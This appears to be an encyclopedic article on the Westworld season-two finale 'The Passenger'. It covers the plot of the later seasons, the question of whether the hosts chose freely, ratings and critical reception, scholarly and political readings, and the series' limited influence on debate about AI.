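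Encryption can stop an intruder from reading or altering the Sublime, but not from cutting its power. No one breaks the encryption in the third season. The season's villain, Engerraund Serac, who uses a supercomputer to direct people's lives, has Dolores's memories destroyed one by one in search of the key (TVLine, *Westworld Season 3 Finale Recap*, 2020), but she does not have it. According to *Time*, she had entrusted it to Bernard because she did not trust herself with it.

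By the fourth season, the Sublime's servers are at the Hoover Dam, and the threat comes from another host, a copy of William. He makes humans and hosts kill one another across the world, then goes to the dam to shut the Sublime down. The Hale host stops him with a gun that Bernard hid for her. She then uploads Dolores to the Sublime and crushes her own pearl.

Dolores was therefore right that the Sublime depends on machines that an enemy can reach. But hosts outside it also depend on vulnerable machines, including their own pearls, and the world she preferred was no safer. Joy told TV Insider that life on Earth as we know it is over. The Sublime outlasts it, and inside, Dolores rebuilds the park for one last test of whether sentient life can be saved. HBO cancelled the series in November 2022, so viewers never learn whether she succeeds, as Meinecke (2023) notes in *Review of Westworld, season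 4*.

### Did the hosts choose it?

The strength of Bernard's reply to Dolores depends on the choice he is defending, which Ford helped shape. In the season's eighth episode, Ford tells Akecheta to lead his people to a new world after Ford's death, which Ford also planned, so the hosts who run for the Door are doing what he wanted.

After the first season, Nolan and Joy disagreed in TVLine's *Westworld EPs Tackle Burning Finale Q* (2016) about whether Dolores was merely doing Ford's bidding when she shot him. After the second, Nolan said in an interview collected by SpoilerTV (2018) that Ford is "not the author of this evolution, but he's an underwriter of it". In other words, Ford improved the hosts' chances and left the decisions to them.

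The writers' clearest example of a free act is Maeve's in the first-season finale. She is programmed to escape to the mainland, but after boarding the train she sees a mother with her daughter and gets off to look for her own. Favard notes that Nolan and Joy stressed in interviews that this was free will. But if an act is free only when it departs from the script, the hosts at the Door do not act freely, since they follow Ford's script to the end.

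The philosopher Alfred Mele devised a case that closely resembles Ford's. A goddess, Diana, assembles a fertilised egg, arranging its atoms so that thirty years later the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a particular act. Ernie grows up normally, thinks the matter over and does it. Some philosophers conclude that Ernie is not free. Many compatibilists reply that his reasons are his own, and that it makes no difference whether a goddess or chance arranged the atoms.

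These compatibilists care more about how Ford treated the hosts than about the fact that he had a plan. His story about a new world was true, unlike the stories the park had given them. Akecheta had been looking for a way out for years, so the offer matched something he already wanted. Dolores saw the same Door and refused it. However, the hosts were under attack and could not try the Sublime before leaving their bodies. Refugees decide under similar pressure, and few people would send them back on the grounds that their choice was not free, but the pressure is a reason to leave the hosts a way to return.

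By the time Dolores returns to the Forge in Hale's body, she has decided to save the Sublime. Her only explanation to Bernard is that hosts can learn and that she has changed her mind. Birth.Movies.Death.'s *WESTWORLD Review* (2018) took this to mean that the virtual cage would do for the other hosts until she had made the real world ready for them. Joy gave TheWrap a less strategic reason, which is that Dolores realises she was wrong to take away other hosts' choices, first Teddy's and then those of everyone who wanted to leave, even if she was right about the danger. For the same reason, she rebuilds Bernard as what Joy, speaking to GamesRadar, called "a check to her own hubris".

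This is a better motive than the episode provides, and it does not quite match what Dolores does. She uploads Teddy, the only host there who had chosen to die, and then locks the Sublime without asking anyone inside whether they might want to come out.

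## How critics, viewers and scholars received it

About 1.56 million people in the United States watched the finale when HBO first broadcast it, 30 per cent fewer than the 2.24 million who had watched the first season's finale. Most of the loss came early in the season, which opened with 2.06 million viewers and was down to 1.63 million by the third episode. The finale drew as many viewers as the episode before it. People who watched recordings over the next few days raised the total to about 2.6 million. Neither figure includes viewers on HBO's streaming services, so the real audience was larger.

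The review website Rotten Tomatoes counts 73 per cent of the episode's 44 reviews as favourable, the lowest score of the season, though critics' average mark was 7.7 out of 10. Viewers seem to have lost more enthusiasm for the series than critics did. According to Rotten Tomatoes' *Season 1* and *Westworld — Season 2*, critics' approval slipped only from 87 to 86 per cent between the two seasons, while viewers' approval fell from 93 to 76. But anyone can leave a rating there, even years later, so some of that drop may come from people who disliked later seasons.

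The episode received an Emmy nomination for its visual effects but lost to *Game of Thrones*. Jeffrey Wright, who plays Bernard, submitted it to represent his work when he was nominated for best lead actor in a drama. He lost, but Thandiwe Newton won the supporting actress award for playing Maeve that season.

### The puzzle and the story underneath

Many critics admitted they could not follow the episode. The Daily Beast's reviewer, in *‘Westworld’ Season 2’s Insane Finale*, watched it twice, wrote down all the plot points and still had no idea what had happened. Kelly Lawler of *USA Today*, in a review that WSB-TV carried as *'Westworld' season finale recap*, called it less an episode of television than an explosion. Hugo Rifkind of *The Times* thought it might have been brilliant, but said he would have to watch it again. The makers had already tried to simplify it. The director, Frederick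 Toye, said the scene in which Emily tests William was originally near the middle of the script, but they moved it to after the credits because it would have confused people there.

Critics disagreed about whether the puzzle was hiding a good story. The A.V. Club's *On Westworld, revelations come when you most expect them*, which gave the episode a B+, said it was. Maeve finds her daughter and gives her up to save her, and Dolores loses everything and then wins, which would make a satisfying end to a season if told plainly. But the writers hold back what the characters are doing to reveal it later, and the payoffs feel rushed. For example, viewers have about five minutes to get used to Ford's return before they learn that Bernard is imagining him.

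In *“Westworld” thoughts, Season Two, Episode Ten*, an extract from his *Rolling Stone* review, Sean Collins (2018) wrote that without its time jumps the season is just a road movie in which everyone heads for the same valley. He had nothing against that kind of story, which is as old as the *Odyssey*, but he thought it needed a sense of distance and a destination. He found the park's size vague, and complained that a bunker is always nearby when a character needs one and that the valley looks like all the other rocks. Nussbaum took up the critic Todd VanDerWerff's suggestion that the series makes more sense as something to play than to watch. Its locations and revelations are arranged like the levels of a video game. She pointed out that a player who finishes a level has at least solved something, whereas a viewer just gets the next level.

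The best defence came from Cinema St. Louis, whose reviewer preferred this season's big surprise to the first season's, when William and the Man in Black turn out to be the same man thirty years apart. The earlier twist was a trick on the audience, whereas this season's timeline is muddled because Bernard scrambled his own memories to protect the hosts, which makes the confusion part of the plot. This justifies Bernard's confusion, but not William's scene after the credits, which has nothing to do with Bernard's memory and baffled reviewers most.

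The reviewer at Den of Geek, who gave the finale 3.5 stars out of 5, called the revelation about Hale the best twist on television that year. Copies of human minds break down in host bodies, but the twist avoids this problem because the false Hale has a host's mind and is only imitating her. The same reviewer found the imaginary Ford one twist too many and noticed a plot hole: Strand's team takes days to visit the most valuable building in the park, and nobody has searched Dolores's body for the missing pearl.

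Birth.Movies.Death.'s reviewer suspected that the creators were trying to outwit the fans on Reddit, who had worked out much of the first season in advance. That may have pleased the fans, but Newsday's critic thought the show now discouraged newcomers from watching. The critic still judged the finale a triumph because it stayed true to the series.

### The scenes that moved people

Critics who agreed on little else liked the scenes at the Door. The A.V. Club's reviewer found Akecheta's reunion with Kohana lovely and the battle before it thrilling. Empire's reviewer also liked the reunion, and a second reviewer for Den of Geek found it and Maeve's death the most moving parts of the episode. Theresa DeLucci, in *Westworld Season 2 Finale, “The Passenger”* (2018), called Maeve the heart of the series and threatened to stop watching if the writers did not bring her back. One of her readers reported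 crying several times, mainly when Maeve sends her daughter away with another mother. Another was happy for Akecheta but cared about little else in the episode.

Two reviewers compared the scene to the Book of Exodus but saw different characters as Moses. DeLucci thought Akecheta made a great Moses because he leads his people to the promised land. Den of Geek's first reviewer chose Maeve because, like Moses, she gets her people there but cannot enter herself. Partway through, that reviewer also realised that this was a story about refugees trying to cross a border before a powerful institution can stop them.

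These scenes probably worked because the writers told them simply. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought Maeve's story worked best because it was the most straightforward. Collins made a similar point about Akecheta's own episode, "Kiksuya", which stays with one character for an hour and lets viewers feel what he could lose. Gizmodo Australia's reviewer enjoyed the finale but found Maeve's part in it perfunctory. Hooton, who thought the episode rescued a season that had nearly lost him, complained that death means little in a series where characters can move to new bodies. That objection applies to Maeve in particular. Several reviewers noticed that Delos puts her friends Felix and Sylvester in charge of salvaging the dead hosts, and correctly guessed that she would return.

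### Shallow, bleak or both

The System's theory of human nature divided critics more sharply. Lewton Bus' *WESTWORLD Season 2* responded with "Whoop-de-doo." The A.V. Club's reviewer called the show's ideas "comically shallow" at times, and thought the writers had not shown that they understood people well enough to generalize about them. If almost every guest comes to the park to kill and have sex, it is easy to conclude that humans are simple. The reviewer also asked how the theory explains Ford, who is a good counterexample because he rejected Arnold's view of the hosts for years and then risked everything on it.

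Nussbaum suspected that the show's cynicism about people was an excuse for its thin characters. Her example was William, a sociopath who somehow doesn't realize he is one until his thirties. Den of Geek's first reviewer thought the series was better for not making William sympathetic, and read him as a warning about toxic masculinity and obsessive fans. Both could be right, because a character can work as a warning without being believable.

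Others found the bleakness interesting. Birth.Movies.Death.'s reviewer grouped the finale with *Ex Machina*, *Blade Runner 2049* and *Alien: Covenant* as stories in which humanity is a lost cause and its artificial creations offer hope of something better. The reviewer also thought the season had explored its ideas thoroughly and become a "surprisingly emotional show about existential despair". John Iadarola of *What the Flick?!* thought its discussion of free will was probably as sophisticated as television gets, though he saw severe limits in it. DeLucci called the episode "lovely, confounding, misanthropic" and mostly enjoyed it anyway.

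The Daily Beast's reviewer complained that by making humans predictable, the finale seemed to dismiss the question the series began with, which was whether people who could behave as they liked would choose the white hat or the black one. But a choice can matter even if a machine could have predicted it. Guests who choose the black hat still hurt the hosts, and the finale gives viewers more reason to care about that.

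### Scholarly and political readings

Amandine Faucheux needed two rewatches of the second and third seasons before she appreciated them. In *Review of WESTWORLD, Seasons 2-3 (2016, TV)*, published in the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, Faucheux (2021) treats Dolores and Maeve as opposite responses to becoming conscious, with Dolores wanting vengeance and Maeve wanting escape. The contrast fits Dolores better than Maeve, who wants escape for her daughter and dies fighting for it. Akecheta would be a closer match for the desire to escape.

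Faucheux is more original on the men. Teddy and Hector begin as Western heroes, a gunslinger and a bandit. By the end of the second season, the women make the decisions, and Teddy has the part Westerns usually give to a woman, the lover too gentle to follow the hero into violence. She also argues that hosts and guests are victims of the same company, which sells both an illusion of freedom while it collects what it needs to control them. This makes the guest data more important than the robot uprising and leads into the third season, in which Dolores sets out to free humans from a machine that plans their lives.

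Favard treats the hosts as fictional characters who find out what they are. A character in a novel or series behaves like a person but has no inner life, rather like a philosophical zombie, yet audiences still care about it. At first, the hosts resemble characters in old episodic television, who forgot everything between episodes. Once Ford's update lets them remember, they acquire histories and grief, like characters in a modern serial. The comparison is more useful for understanding television than machine minds, because a host in the story can suffer, unlike a character on the page.

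Favard's approach does help explain the Door. He notes that stories almost always need a conflict or an obstacle. Ford gives the hosts a world without Delos's storylines, and once they are in it, the writers have little to tell about them. As soon as Akecheta crossed, DeLucci regretted that viewers probably would not see him again for a long time. Akecheta returned four years later, for part of one episode.

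Akecheta's departure is also awkward for the series' treatment of Native Americans. For most of two seasons the Ghost Nation are painted raiders who frighten settlers, as in many Westerns. "Kiksuya", which Akecheta narrates mostly in Lakota, reveals that they were trying to save other hosts. Faucheux counts it among the season's strongest episodes, and Nussbaum thought it at least hinted at the racism in the park's premise. The finale then removes Akecheta's people from the physical world. In *The Vanishing American* (1982), the historian Brian Dippie traced the long-standing white American belief that Native people were bound to disappear. The end of the Ghost Nation's story fits that belief uncomfortably well, even though they choose to leave and find happiness.

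The Representation Project's *Sweet Dream or Beautiful Nightmare*, written the morning after the broadcast, is more cheerful. It says the episode finally made clear that the heroes were the women and the people of colour, especially the women of colour, and that the villains were rich old white men. Maeve and William fit this reading, but Hale does not, because she is a Black woman who runs the company's operation in the park and orders the massacre at the Door.

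The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction compares the series with Crichton's film, in which Yul Brynner plays a robot gunslinger who hunts the guests. The series turns him into the Man in Black, a human who hunts the hosts. The encyclopedia's entry describes the human visitors as a Martian archaeologist might, as a species about to become "yesterday". This description is nearly literal by the fourth season, when, as Meinecke explains, Hale is trying to build a perfect world for hosts at the humans' expense.

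### After the later seasons

The third season was a rough test of whether the puzzle had obscured a good story. The writers told it mostly in order and set it outside the park, as Lawler had hoped. Critics liked it less than the second season. Its Rotten Tomatoes score is 73 per cent, 13 points lower, and the fourth season's is 75. In *Deus Ex* (2020), Nussbaum thought the series still looked dramatic but meant nothing when she stopped to think about it. The A.V. Club's reviewer found the third-season finale shiny, slow and "kind of dumb". These verdicts suggest that the muddled timeline was not the series' only problem, although the new season had also lost the park and, in Faucheux's view, gained a cartoonish villain.

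Viewers in 2018 did not know whose minds were in the five pearls that Dolores carried out of the park. The third season revealed that most were copies of Dolores, a possibility that Den of Geek's first reviewer had considered and rejected. Faucheux thought this was a stroke of genius, because bringing back old favourites would have been easier and because the copies gradually become different people. It also makes the finale a little sadder on a second viewing, since Dolores appears to be rescuing other hosts but is mostly carrying copies of herself.

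Some critics later missed the confusion of the earlier seasons. According to Rotten Tomatoes, Rifkind said in his 2022 review of the fourth season for *The Times* that he had no idea what was going on, but in the good way that reminded him of the first two seasons. HBO cancelled the series that November, and HBO's owner removed all four seasons from its streaming service the following month.

Den of Geek's first reviewer noted in 2018 that the finale came very close to being an ending for the whole series. New viewers could reasonably stop there, because Akecheta is safe, Dolores is free, and Bernard walks through a door into the real world. The fourth season's finale, by contrast, ends before Dolores's last test is over.

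### Influence on debate about AI

There is little evidence that "The Passenger" itself changed how people think about AI. Writers and researchers use the series as an example, but they usually mean the park. In April 2018, two months before the finale, the psychologist Paul Bloom and the writer Sam Harris published an essay in *The New York Times* asking what would be wrong with cruelty to robots like the hosts. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model, who made plans, gossiped and organised a party. Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, called it a digital Westworld. He was thinking of townspeople who do not know that their world is artificial, a situation the hosts escape in the finale.

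The paper by Iglesias, Earp and colleagues on digital copies of people comes closer to showing that the series influenced research, but it uses the series only as an illustration. Research's influence on the series is much easier to trace, through Eagleman's advice to the writers and Nolan's reading about free will. Their interviews brought that research to fans, but they don't show that the finale changed what researchers or policymakers did.
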